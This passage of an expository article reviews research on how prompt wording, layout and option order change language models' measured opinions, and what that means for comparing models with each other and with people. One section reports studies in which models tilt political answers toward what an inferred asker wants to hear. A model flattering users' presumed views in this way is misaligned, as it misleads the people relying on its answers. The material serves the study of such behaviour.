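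The consistency score also counts a move from "strongly agree" to "agree" as a change of answer. To avoid this, Labat and colleagues merged their five-point scale into agree, neutral and disagree. The score of the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, then rose from 59 to 77 percent. Part of the gain is automatic, because even a model that spread its answers evenly over the five points would rise from 20 to 40 percent.

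When the researcher has answer shares for each format, total variation distance is more informative. If the shares for need, benefit and lottery are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one format and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in another, then

distance = ½ × (|0.6 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.4| + |0.1 − 0.2|) = 0.2.

A distance of 0.2 means that 20 percent of the answers would have to move to another option to turn one set of shares into the other. The distance can be small when the most common answer changes and large when it stays the same. If support for need drops from 51 to 49 percent in a two-option question, the most common answer changes but the distance is only 0.02. If it drops from 90 to 60 percent, the most common answer stays the same but the distance is 0.3.

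### Telling a format effect from noise

Sampling noise can also make two sets of answer shares differ. Suppose a model's true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in both formats. With sixty replies per format, the two sets of observed shares will be about 0.09 apart on average. With ten replies per format, they will be about 0.2 apart, as large as the distance in the example above. Running the same format twice shows how much of the distance between formats could be noise.

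Random sampling also lowers consistency scores. A model that picks "need" 70 percent of the time in every format will score about 0.7 if the researcher runs each format once, even though format has no effect on it. Setting the temperature to 0 avoids this, but then a small shift in an option's probability, such as from 51 to 49 percent, changes the answer.

Current models' answers often vary little between runs, as in Dickerson and colleagues' kidney study. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models 50 clinical cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and asked for a decision on each case ten times at temperature 1. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases. When 25 physicians answered the cases, neither recommendation won more than 70 percent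 support in 24 of the 50, but the models' answers were no more varied on the cases that divided the physicians. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, also found little variation when they gave eight models, ten times each, a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and interesting.

Answers vary more between identical runs on other tasks and with other models. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji that went with a tweet. On more than half of the tweets, five identical runs did not all give the same answer, even at a temperature of 0.2. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models three times whether each argument was persuasive. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgement all three times on 89.8 percent of items, but MiniMax-M2.5 did so on only 58.5 percent. A format effect large enough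 to detect in GPT-5.5 could therefore be too small to distinguish from the variation between MiniMax-M2.5's runs.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna's score for labelling emotions had a standard deviation of 0.008 across four prompts and 0.009 between two runs of the same prompt. Anyone who ran each prompt only once could easily have mistaken noise for an effect of the wording.

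### Opinions compared with facts

Kamal and colleagues tested whether opinions are less stable than factual answers. They used models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The factual items came from tests of academic knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC) and cultural knowledge (CulturalBench). The subjective items came from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and ValueBench, a set of statements about values. Mean consistency was 0.849 on factual items and 0.787 on subjective ones, but the difference depended heavily on what the researchers changed:

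| Kind of change | Factual items | Subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

On subjective items, about 26 percent of the layout variants produced an answer other than the model's most common one, compared with 11 percent of the paraphrases. Changing the layout therefore seems to have moved opinions more than rewording the instruction did. The comparison is rough, though, because when a kind of change has fewer variants, the minimum possible share of answers matching the most common one is higher.

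The figures for option order look too low. Suppose a model always picks "need", and the researcher rotates the options so that "need" is A, then B, then C. Comparing the answers by content gives a consistency of 1, but comparing them by letter gives only 1/3. Kamal and colleagues describe tracking the correct answer through each shuffle "when one exists", but they don't explain how they tracked answers to opinion questions.

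Even the factual figure of 0.485 is suspiciously low. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly in every order, its average consistency must be at least 0.8, because the correct answers alone make up 80 percent of its replies. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that small models from the same four families got between 83 and 90 percent of questions right on a version of ARC. Kamal and colleagues may have tested weaker models, or they may have counted option letters rather than the answers they stood for.

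The main result doesn't depend on the option-order row. Without that row, the averages rise to 0.910 for factual items and 0.863 for subjective ones, and the gap narrows from 0.062 to 0.046.

The study also forced a choice in every prompt, so its results don't show how format affects a model that is free to decline. Running the models at temperature 0 may have exaggerated small shifts. Kamal and colleagues name only the model families, so "Llama" could mean a small model from 2023 or a much larger one from 2025. The families differed in which changes affected them, and Qwen's answers changed least when the options changed position.

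### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring creates much of the prompt sensitivity that researchers attribute to models. They gave seven models six tests with factual or mathematical answers, using 12 versions of the prompt for each. When they scored ARC by comparing the probabilities of the options, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model instead checked each full reply against the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Rankings of four open-weight models also became more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

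Scores can stay steady even when answers change, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' tests of tables. Hua and colleagues had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each test. The markers gave the replies to all 12 prompts the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73 percent of the questions, but on only 52 percent of those from GPQA, a difficult science test.

These individual changes matter more for opinions, because a researcher who reports that a model favours need is making a claim about one item. That claim fails if the model favours the lottery in another layout.

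The mismatches that Wang and colleagues found between first tokens and full replies suggest that part of the argument also applies to opinions. A second model can classify full replies to opinion questions too, if it is asked to identify the option a reply supports. Chandak and colleagues used this method, and their classifier agreed with a human reviewer on all 50 replies they checked.

Hedged replies are harder to classify. "It depends, but need usually matters most" could count as a vote for need or as no answer. Hua and colleagues' judge could compare each reply with the correct answer, but a judge of opinions has to decide how clear a preference must be to count. A lenient judge could make a model look stable by reading the same choice into every vague reply, and a strict one could make it look evasive.

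Scoring also doesn't easily explain why layout affected Kamal's subjective items more than the factual ones, since both came with the same answer instruction. Scoring could still explain the difference if models hedge or refuse more on opinions, leaving more replies that are hard to match to an option. Having people read the full replies to both kinds of item would test this.

### The subject of the question

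How consistently a model answers can depend on the question. Labat and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when a model gives the same answer to every version of a question and about 1.58 when its answers are evenly split between agree, neutral and disagree. Across their seven most consistent models, average entropy was 0.32 for the claim that employers should favour men over women, and every model mostly disagreed with it in all eight languages. For the claim that having children is a duty to society, average entropy was 1.36.

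The contrast was just as strong within one model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.11 on using taxes to prevent pollution and 1.56 on putting work before leisure. Knowing which of the eight languages a prompt used would reduce the uncertainty about the answer to the work question by 0.51, or about a third. Most of the remaining uncertainty must come from the option order, the labels and the last character of the prompt.

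Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have made their answers consistent on discrimination and the environment but not on work and family. That would fit the pattern, but they didn't test it by comparing models with and without such training.

An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), found a similar difference. It used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, some controversial and some not. It measured inconsistency as a distance between answer shares, with a maximum of about 0.46 when there are two options. Llama 3 70B scored 0 on questions about women's rights in the United States and about 0.4, close to the maximum, on questions about euthanasia.

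These two scores compare different questions on the same topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Someone could reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other, so the euthanasia score doesn't reflect only instability. But Moore and colleagues also found that models were less consistent on controversial topics even when the questions were only paraphrases of each other. Their human participants' consistency also varied by topic, and their average inconsistency across related questions was 0.29, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3.

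How far answers move may depend on the kind of answer a question calls for, as well as its subject. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested four models with five wordings of each prompt. The models' reports of their own values shifted moderately with the wording, while their decisions in tasks guided by a value barely changed. A question about a particular patient might therefore give steadier results than the general treatment question, but it would measure something narrower.

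### Size, training and reasoning

Larger models usually change their answers less when the prompt changes. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) gave six instruction-tuned models 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They collected 30 replies to each prompt to separate real leanings from noise. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave the same response across six wordings of the instruction for 35.9 percent of the statements, compared with 51.8 percent for the 13-billion version and 74.8 percent for the 70-billion version.

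Model size helped less with negated statements. Ceron and colleagues compared the models with six students on 50 of the statements. The largest Llama 2 matched the students when a statement was paraphrased, with agreement scores of 0.89 and 0.90. A consistent respondent should switch sides when a statement is negated, giving a score close to −1. The students scored −0.69 and the model −0.36. So a model can keep its answer through many rewordings partly because it isn't responding closely enough to the statement's meaning.

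The effect of size also depends on the measure. These are Labat and colleagues' results for four sizes of Qwen 2.5:

| Parameters | Consistency, five-point scale | Consistency, three-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| 14 billion | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| 32 billion | 50.5% | 64.4% |
| 72 billion | 58.8% | 73.0% |

Answers on the five-point scale became more consistent with each step up in model size. But the 32-billion-parameter model's answers switched between agree, disagree and neutral more often than the smallest model's.

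On factual tests, scale reduces the accuracy lost when prompts change, but doesn't eliminate it. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra punctuation, irrelevant text and paraphrases to six multiple-choice tests. They took the worst result for each kind of change and averaged the losses in accuracy. Llama 3.1 lost 11.5 points with 8 billion parameters and 5.7 with 70 billion. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.1, more than the 4.6 lost by a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters. Romanou and colleagues note that some of this variation may be noise because they ran each prompt once.

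Studies disagree about whether training a model to follow instructions makes its opinions steadier. Kandlinger and colleagues found that it halved the variance in survey responses, and Ceron and colleagues got no reliable answers from base models. But Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than most of their instruction-tuned versions. The studies may disagree because they measure different things. If a base model gives two options 52 and 48 percent in one wording and 48 and 52 in the next, Moore's distance between the two sets of answers is close to zero even though the model shows no clear preference, so a low distance doesn't necessarily mean a stable opinion.

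Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make a model's answers more consistent. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 20 subjective topics, asking each question five times in the same form. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, with higher scores for closer answers. Telling the models to reason first lowered the score for nine of the ten. Llama 3.3 70B went from 0.99 to 0.96, and to 0.93 when it also had to review its reasoning. Each run can generate a different argument, which may change the answer. Because the format stayed the same, this is evidence about noise, so researchers need more repetitions when a model reasons.

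In Romanou and colleagues' factual tests, step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but did little to reduce the effect of typos, missing words and extra spaces. Those changes lowered its score by 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 points with it.

Kour and colleagues also report that newer versions of models took less consistent sides within a topic. The consistency score of IBM's Granite 8B, for instance, fell from 0.56 to 0.42 between versions 3 and 3.2. But its answers also became much less neutral, and a model that always chose "neutral" would score as perfectly consistent. The newer version may therefore take sides more often without being more erratic.

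### Stability in the newest models

Some of the newest models hardly respond to format at all, at least on one task. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50 percent chance of winning 20 tokens and a sure amount, which varied from 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which a model would switch from the gamble. They then measured how far this switching point moved, in tokens:

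| Model | Repeating the prompt | Option order | Amounts shown together or separately | Reply format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The repetition column gives a standard deviation, and the others give the largest gap between versions. Higher numbers mean less stability, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although the paper's text describes it as the most stable. Noise probably can't explain why its answers shifted when the option order changed or the amounts were shown together, but it might explain the gap between reply formats. If each estimate had a standard deviation of 0.31, the largest gap among three equivalent formats would be about 0.5 by chance.

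Mikaelson and colleagues think the other three models give stable answers because they calculate the gamble's average value, 0.5 × 20 = 10 tokens, which is the same however the prompt presents the options. The history of OpenAI's models supports this explanation. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, the switching point moved towards the average value as the answers became less sensitive to format. Early models also came closer to that value when the prompt asked for reasoning or showed all the amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

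Opinion questions usually offer nothing to calculate, so the researchers also tested realistic scenarios in which models didn't simply maximise the average outcome. In scenarios with a strict threshold, such as a bridge that would close if a number fell too low, changes to the prompt moved the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardised scale. It moved by 0.15 to 0.24 in scenarios where a bad result only meant less of something, such as revenue or trips, and the text didn't make clear whether caution was appropriate.

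Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model's answers are stable when it can apply a single rule to the scenario, whichever rule that is. This would explain why answers are stable on sex discrimination in hiring, where one principle seems to decide the answer, but not on whether work should come before leisure. The plain treatment question is more like the question about work and leisure, because it requires a choice between rules and gives no reason to prefer one.

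## Why format effects complicate comparisons of opinions

A format effect complicates comparisons when it differs between models, such as when a table lowers support for treating the sickest patient in one model and raises it in another. If the table lowered support by ten points in every model, the models would stay in the same order and the same distance apart.

Statisticians separate these cases by splitting each score into parts:

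score = overall mean + model + format + model-by-format interaction + noise

The model term is the difference between one model's average across formats and the overall mean. The format term is the average shift that a format causes across models. The interaction is any further shift specific to one model under one format, leaving aside sampling noise.

Suppose two models choose need at the following rates, with enough runs to make the noise negligible:

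| | Plain | Described | Tabular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| A's lead, in points | +10 | −5 | −20 | −5 |

Model A averages 2.5 points below the overall mean of 52.5, and model B averages 2.5 points above it. The plain format adds 2.5 points on average. If the format affected both models equally, A would score 52.5 − 2.5 + 2.5 = 52.5 in the plain format. It actually scores 60, so its interaction term is +7.5, and B's is −7.5. In the table format, A's is −7.5 and B's is +7.5.

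When a researcher subtracts B's score from A's in the same format, the overall mean and the format term cancel. What remains is the difference between the model terms plus the difference between the interactions:

- plain: −5 + 15 = +10
- described: −5 + 0 = −5
- tabular: −5 − 15 = −20

A researcher who used the plain prompt would report that A favours need more than B does, and one who used the table would report the reverse. Both would be reporting their data correctly. The average of −5 also depends on which formats are included. Without the table, A would lead by 2.5 points.

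Some interactions appear only because results are measured in percentage points, and a rate near 100 percent has little room to rise. But a format that shifts every model's log-odds equally cannot change which model is ahead, so a reversal like the one between A and B means that the format affected the two models differently.

### Giving every model the same prompt

Giving all models the same prompt is better than giving them different ones. If A got the plain prompt and B got the table, both would score 60 percent and the researcher would report a tie. But even with identical prompts, as in each column above, A ranged from 10 points ahead of B to 20 points behind. A shared prompt removes the effect that format has on both models equally, but not the interaction, which is the difference in how format affects each model. A researcher who tests only one format can't tell how much of the gap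 comes from the interaction.

Running each prompt more times doesn't remove the interaction between model and format, because the interaction is the same in every run. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated data in which three models grade 120 pieces of writing under four prompts. Agreement between repeated runs of the same model and prompt was between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 is perfect. When differences between prompts and models also counted as error, the reliability of a single grade was 0.74, and running the same prompt five times raised it to only 0.78. Kishore's models are the graders, while in an opinion survey they are the respondents, but in both cases repeated runs don't average out differences between prompts and models.

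Different models may infer different situations from the same prompt. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 Pew survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans, and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. Without information about the asker, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the asker claimed, in one added sentence, to be a conservative Republican, the range was 14 to 43 percent, so the gap between the highest and lowest models grew from seven points to 29.

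The plain prompt also seems to give models clues about who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. The models also picked the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted to hear 75 percent of the time on average, with a range of 60 to 93 percent across models. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that these reports may not reflect what produces the models' answers. If they do, the same plain question pushes some models to the left more strongly than others.

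Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, provides a real case of reversed rankings. Four small models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey, either with a bare score or with their reasoning first. The figures below are the average squared difference from Americans' mean answers, after rescaling every answer to run from 0 to 1, so lower means closer:

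| Model | Score only, temperature 0 | Reasoning first, temperature 0 | Score only, sampled | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.199 | 0.074 | 0.062 |

At temperature 0, Qwen is the closest of the four models to Americans when it gives only a score and the furthest away when it reasons first. For comparison, the difference between the United States and Britain is 0.009, and between Germany and Iran 0.069. The models answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so an unusual early answer may have affected many later ones. The sampled runs are less erratic, and Mistral is closest in both of those columns. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that Mistral is the closest model, but can tell little about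 the order of the other three.

A ranking of models is more likely to stay the same across prompt formats if the interactions between model and format are small compared with the gaps between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests based on German public-sector work, compared 15 models under prompts that ranged from generic to specific. The typical model's overall score moved by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Strong models stayed clearly ahead of weak ones, but models in the middle were so close that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one by several places. These tests did not measure opinions, but well-trained models often give similar answers to opinion questions, so many of them may be as close together as the middle of that ranking.

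Rankings can be more stable on subjective tasks than on factual ones. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions to models that grade other models' replies. Rank positions changed in 43.3 percent of comparisons between prompts on factual questions, but in none on a test of open-ended dialogue, which the paper classes as subjective.

The effect of format can also depend on the topic, which makes it harder to correct. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured whether 11 models treated opposing sides of political issues even-handedly when prompted in different languages. Language accounted for about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model did. But the average effect of a language was only 1.01 percent of the total variance, compared with 6.42 percent for the combination of language and topic. A single correction for a language such as German would not work,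 because the same language shifted results by different amounts on different topics. Tables could have similarly uneven effects, and then a correction based on questions about medicine would not work for questions about immigration. Kamal and colleagues found that model families differ in which prompt changes affect them, so a correction based on one model might not suit another.

### Models as philosophers and donors

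These problems arise in comparisons of models' philosophical views. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave various models the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Most of the models often agreed with each other, even on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised Freeborn, because companies market models such as Claude and Grok so differently.

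*LLMs views on philosophy 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar exercise with five runs per model. One question was Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a small, certain sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 took only the closed box in every run. The models favored revising racial categories much more often than philosophers did (83 against 32 percent), and more often accepted that consciousness poses a "hard problem" (90 against 62 percent). Another post, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, also found the models unanimous on Newcomb's problem. Its author called it simply an exploration and said that a rigorous version would run the questions thousands of times for each model.

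Even thousands of runs would reduce only the noise, so the format could still explain some of the agreement. If the plain format pushed every model towards the same answer, the models would look more alike, and further from the philosophers, than they are. This is speculation, and it is less plausible for Newcomb's problem than for questions on which the runs split, because order and wording mattered least in Huang's dilemmas when a model had a clear preference.

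The percentages for models and philosophers also measure different things. Thirty-two percent of philosophers is a share of people, while five runs of one model are repeated answers from a single system. Five identical answers show that the model is consistent, but they don't show how much a population of philosophers would disagree. Models still vary too little when asked to play individual philosophers. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* found that the average variance per question was 0.071 among real philosophers and between 0.020 and 0.040 in the models' versions. The models also relied on stereotypes. Real philosophers of biology were 11.4 points more likely than other philosophers to hold a biological view of personal identity, a difference that could be due to chance, while the models predicted a gap of 43 points.

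The wording of a question about charitable giving affected models' answers in an informal test in May 2026. The tester asked ten configurations of seven models where they would give some money if they had it. Half the answers relied on the principles of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. A relative of the tester then put the question in her own words, asking what the models would "do with" the money, and the answers showed less of that influence. Most of the difference seemed to come from her using free versions of the models, but when the tester tried her wording on the paid versions, the answers were still somewhat less like the originals. The tester later added a warning that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than expected.

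The first comparison changed both the model and the wording, so its result mixed every term in the score model. The tester could begin to separate those terms only by trying the new wording on the old models.

### Comparing models with people

A format effect shared by all models cancels when they are compared with each other, but not when they are compared with people. Suppose 55 percent of the public favours need. Two models score 60 and 50 percent with the plain prompt, and a table lowers both by ten points. The models are still ten points apart, but the first has gone from five points above the public to five below it. The public's figure stays the same because people answered the original questionnaire, without the table.

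*Randomness, Not Representation* tested how much prompt format matters for claims that a model shares the values of one culture or another. The researchers gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the direction of the scale and, separately, changed whether the model replied with a number or with the text of the option. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the scale could therefore make a model seem to move from one country's views to another's.

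The researchers also told the models which country's views to represent. With an instruction adapted from earlier work, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt that software had optimised using worked examples, the ratio was 1.94. With either prompt, people from another country would have been a better guide to a country's views than the model, but changing the prompt reduced the measured difference between models and people by two thirds.

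A later experiment retested a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between pairs of outcomes, while the later experiment used rating scales to compare lives in 11 countries. The model's answers again ranked the countries when the scale had no midpoint, but when the scale included "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

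*Randomness, Not Representation* concludes that GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities came largely from the way the question was asked, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. Training might have taught GPT-4o that neutrality is the acceptable answer, while leaving a slant that shows up only when it can't answer neutrally. Pradhan and colleagues found that forced picks predict the slant of a model's advice, which makes this plausible. The experiment does show that GPT-4o's answers rank nationalities when it has to pick one and treat everyone as equal when it can stay neutral, so neither description of its opinions fits both formats.

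Researchers who want models to stand in for survey respondents need them to predict each person's answer and to match the group's overall split, and a format can improve one while worsening the other. Suppose seven of ten people agree with a statement and three disagree. With one prompt, the model predicts the correct seven–three split but gets only four people's answers right. With another, it gets eight people's answers right but predicts a five–five split.

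Something like this happened in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. Three models predicted how 340 Americans had answered two questions about vaccines, using facts such as each person's age, education and political party. On confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, a formal prompt that listed these facts like a survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individuals. It also moved Sonnet's overall distribution of answers away from the real one, while the other two models' distributions moved closer. The table shows roughly how far the average prediction would have to move along the three-point scale to reproduce the real distribution:

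| Model | Casual prompt | Formal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.18 | 0.09 |

With the casual prompt, Sonnet is clearly closer to the public than GPT-5.4-mini is, but the two tie with the formal prompt. The researchers rightly tested this interaction directly, by comparing the size of the change in the two models. A change that is statistically significant in one model but not in the other doesn't show that the models differ, because the second result may just be less precise.

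A follow-up experiment tested the list layout and the formal wording separately, although each still combined several smaller changes. On this question, the list moved Sonnet's distribution 0.090 closer to the public's, and the wording moved it 0.137 further away. A researcher who knew only the combined result might have attributed it to the layout.

Describing a scale can also reverse a model's apparent politics. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) had models play real people from Chile, France and Brazil and choose between pairs of policies. Each person's profile included the number they had chosen on a left–right scale. In one test, the researchers told Qwen3-32B that the ends of the scale meant "extreme left" and "extreme right", which changed between 20.5 and 28.1 percent of its choices,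 depending on the country.

For each policy, the researchers compared the left–right divide among the simulated people with the divide among the real ones. In Chile, the correlation between the two was −0.44 before the ends of the scale were labelled, so the simulated left tended to support what the real right supported. With the labels, it was +0.41. The model had plausibly been misreading the numbers, in which case the labels corrected a mistake.

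It corrected much less than that result suggests, as agreement with the choices of individual people rose by only three to four points. In France, agreement rose by 12.1 points when the policies appeared in one order and fell by 6.0 when they appeared in the other, for an average gain of about three points. The simulated people also remained far too similar to one another. Across the main comparisons in the three countries, the variance in their positions was at most 10.5 percent of the variance among real people. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia conclude that a model's accuracy as a simulated public is always specific to a given prompt and setting.

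Even a model that matches people's average answers may not answer the way people do. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, cites work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires. Scores on statements and on their opposites were negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated in models (+0.61 to +0.81), so a model that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Habits of responding, such as agreeing with everything, explained 81 to 90 percent of the variance in models' answers and 9 to 16 percent in people's.

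Suppose a model and the public both average 4 out of 5 for "The sickest patient should come first". If the model would also give 4 to "The sickest patient should not come first", the match doesn't show that they agree. A questionnaire has measurement invariance when its items measure the same thing in different groups. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving models tests designed for people, treats measurement invariance as a precondition for any comparison between models and people. That may be too strict. *GYROval* notes that some researchers reject the requirement even for comparisons between countries, and that human surveys can also fail it when comparing human populations. But these points don't easily excuse a failure that raises the ratings of both a statement and its opposite.

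### People are sensitive to wording too

A natural reply is that people's answers also change with the wording and order of questions, as they did in the Clinton–Gore poll, and pollsters still report public opinion. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models change in the same way. They took five changes that shift people's answers in a known direction:

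| Change to the question | What people tend to do |
|---|---|
| Ask "Wouldn't you agree that…?" | Agree more often |
| Replace "not allow" with "forbid" | Support the ban less often |
| Reverse the options in a written survey | Favour whichever options now come first |
| Add "don't know" to a scale with a midpoint | Move from the midpoint to "don't know" |
| Remove the midpoint | Move to the mild answers on either side |

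They also added typing errors and scrambled the letters inside words, which earlier research had found not to affect people's answers. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions, 50 times each. No model shifted in the same direction as people on all five changes. The typing errors and scrambled letters significantly shifted every model's answers. Llama 2 70B came closest to the human pattern, but misspellings still affected its answers on three of the five sets of questions.

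Further training on human ratings made the Llama 2 models less sensitive to the changes that sway people and more sensitive to the errors that don't. How well a model matched the public's opinions also didn't predict how well it matched the public's biases. These models are now very old, and Tjuatja and colleagues took the human reactions from earlier studies rather than testing people on the same questions. More recently, Rupprecht and colleagues described the biases in their nine models as human-like, although the models strongly preferred the last option, which is the opposite of what Tjuatja and colleagues expected from people reading a list. Meyer and colleagues' results on opposite statements point to a much deeper difference between models and people.

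Even if models and people were equally sensitive to format, the comparison would still fail unless both moved in the same direction by the same amount. In the score model, people are one more respondent with their own interaction. If the described format raises the public's support for need by eight points and lowers a model's by eight, the two are equally sensitive, but the gap between them changes by 16 points.

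Polling thousands of people also cancels out many individual quirks, such as misreading a question or picking the first option, though not biases that most people share. Every run of a single model has the same quirks, so averaging over runs doesn't remove them.

### What unstable answers show

Researchers who accept this evidence still disagree about how to explain it. One view is that models have no opinions to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* comes close to this view when it calls models' outputs largely constructed in response to how the researcher asks. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a personality questionnaire could produce effectively opposite profiles of the same model. Freeborn is also reluctant to call models' answers beliefs, since they may be inconsistent and may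 belong to a role the prompt has set up.

A second view is that models have opinions only relative to a context. Törnberg and Schimmel propose replacing a model's single position on a political scale with a "response profile" that records how it answers different kinds of people. The strongest evidence for this view is that the shifts they found were orderly, which random instability wouldn't produce. A conservative asker moved all six models to the right, while a progressive asker moved them only slightly further left, as expected if the plain prompt already suggested someone with progressive views. On this view, Röttger and colleagues' advice to make local claims is more than a precaution, because broader claims about a model's opinions wouldn't be true.

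The third view is that a model has a stable leaning and that researchers measure it badly. Törnberg and Schimmel's baseline offers some support, since all six models leaned left on three different questionnaires, a lean the researchers call real. A study of models' internal representations also offers evidence for this view. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted models to play historical figures such as Aristotle, who would deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. The prompts changed what the models said but had little effect on their internal representation of what was true, although some kinds of further training did shift it. A model's answer can therefore change without a similar change in its internal representation. But the Earth's orbit is a matter of fact, and it's unclear whether a model has a comparable internal state for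 a question of values, such as whether need should come before benefit.

Part of the dispute is about what an opinion is. According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), representationalists identify beliefs with internal mental representations, while dispositionalists define them by how they correspond to behaviour, and no theory is generally accepted. A representationalist could accept that a model has a firm opinion that its answers fail to express. For a dispositionalist, answers that vary with the format are evidence about whether the model has an opinion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a third theory, interpretationism, which it attributes to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this theory, having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that others can interpret as rational given those beliefs and desires.

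Interpretationism helps distinguish the effects of different formats in the treatment example. Suppose a model switches from benefit to need after a description explains that "benefit" means years of life. An interpreter can reconcile this with a settled opinion, because a respondent who dislikes favouring the young would also switch. But if the model switches back when the same words are put in a table, no belief about patients explains the change, so it counts against a settled opinion, at least on that question.

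The three views lead to different predictions. If a model has a stable leaning, its average answers over two different sets of formats should roughly agree, and they should predict what it does elsewhere, such as the advice it gives. If its opinions depend on context, the averages will differ, but the model should answer consistently within each context. If it has no opinion at all, neither pattern should appear. Which view fits could easily vary by question. A model that rejects sex discrimination in hiring in almost every version of the prompt behaves as if it has a stable leaning on that question, while its answers on work and leisure may fit one of the other views.

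## Survey designs that vary the format

Every prompt has some format, so a researcher can't remove the format to get at a model's opinion. The alternative is to ask each question in several formats and treat format as part of the experiment:

1. Write down the formats, and the claim the survey will test, before collecting any answers.
2. Check that the formats ask the same question.
3. Cross the features, so that each layout appears with each kind of wording.
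4. Run every prompt several times, all within the same few days.
5. Report the result for each format, the spread across formats, and the share of formats in which the claim holds.

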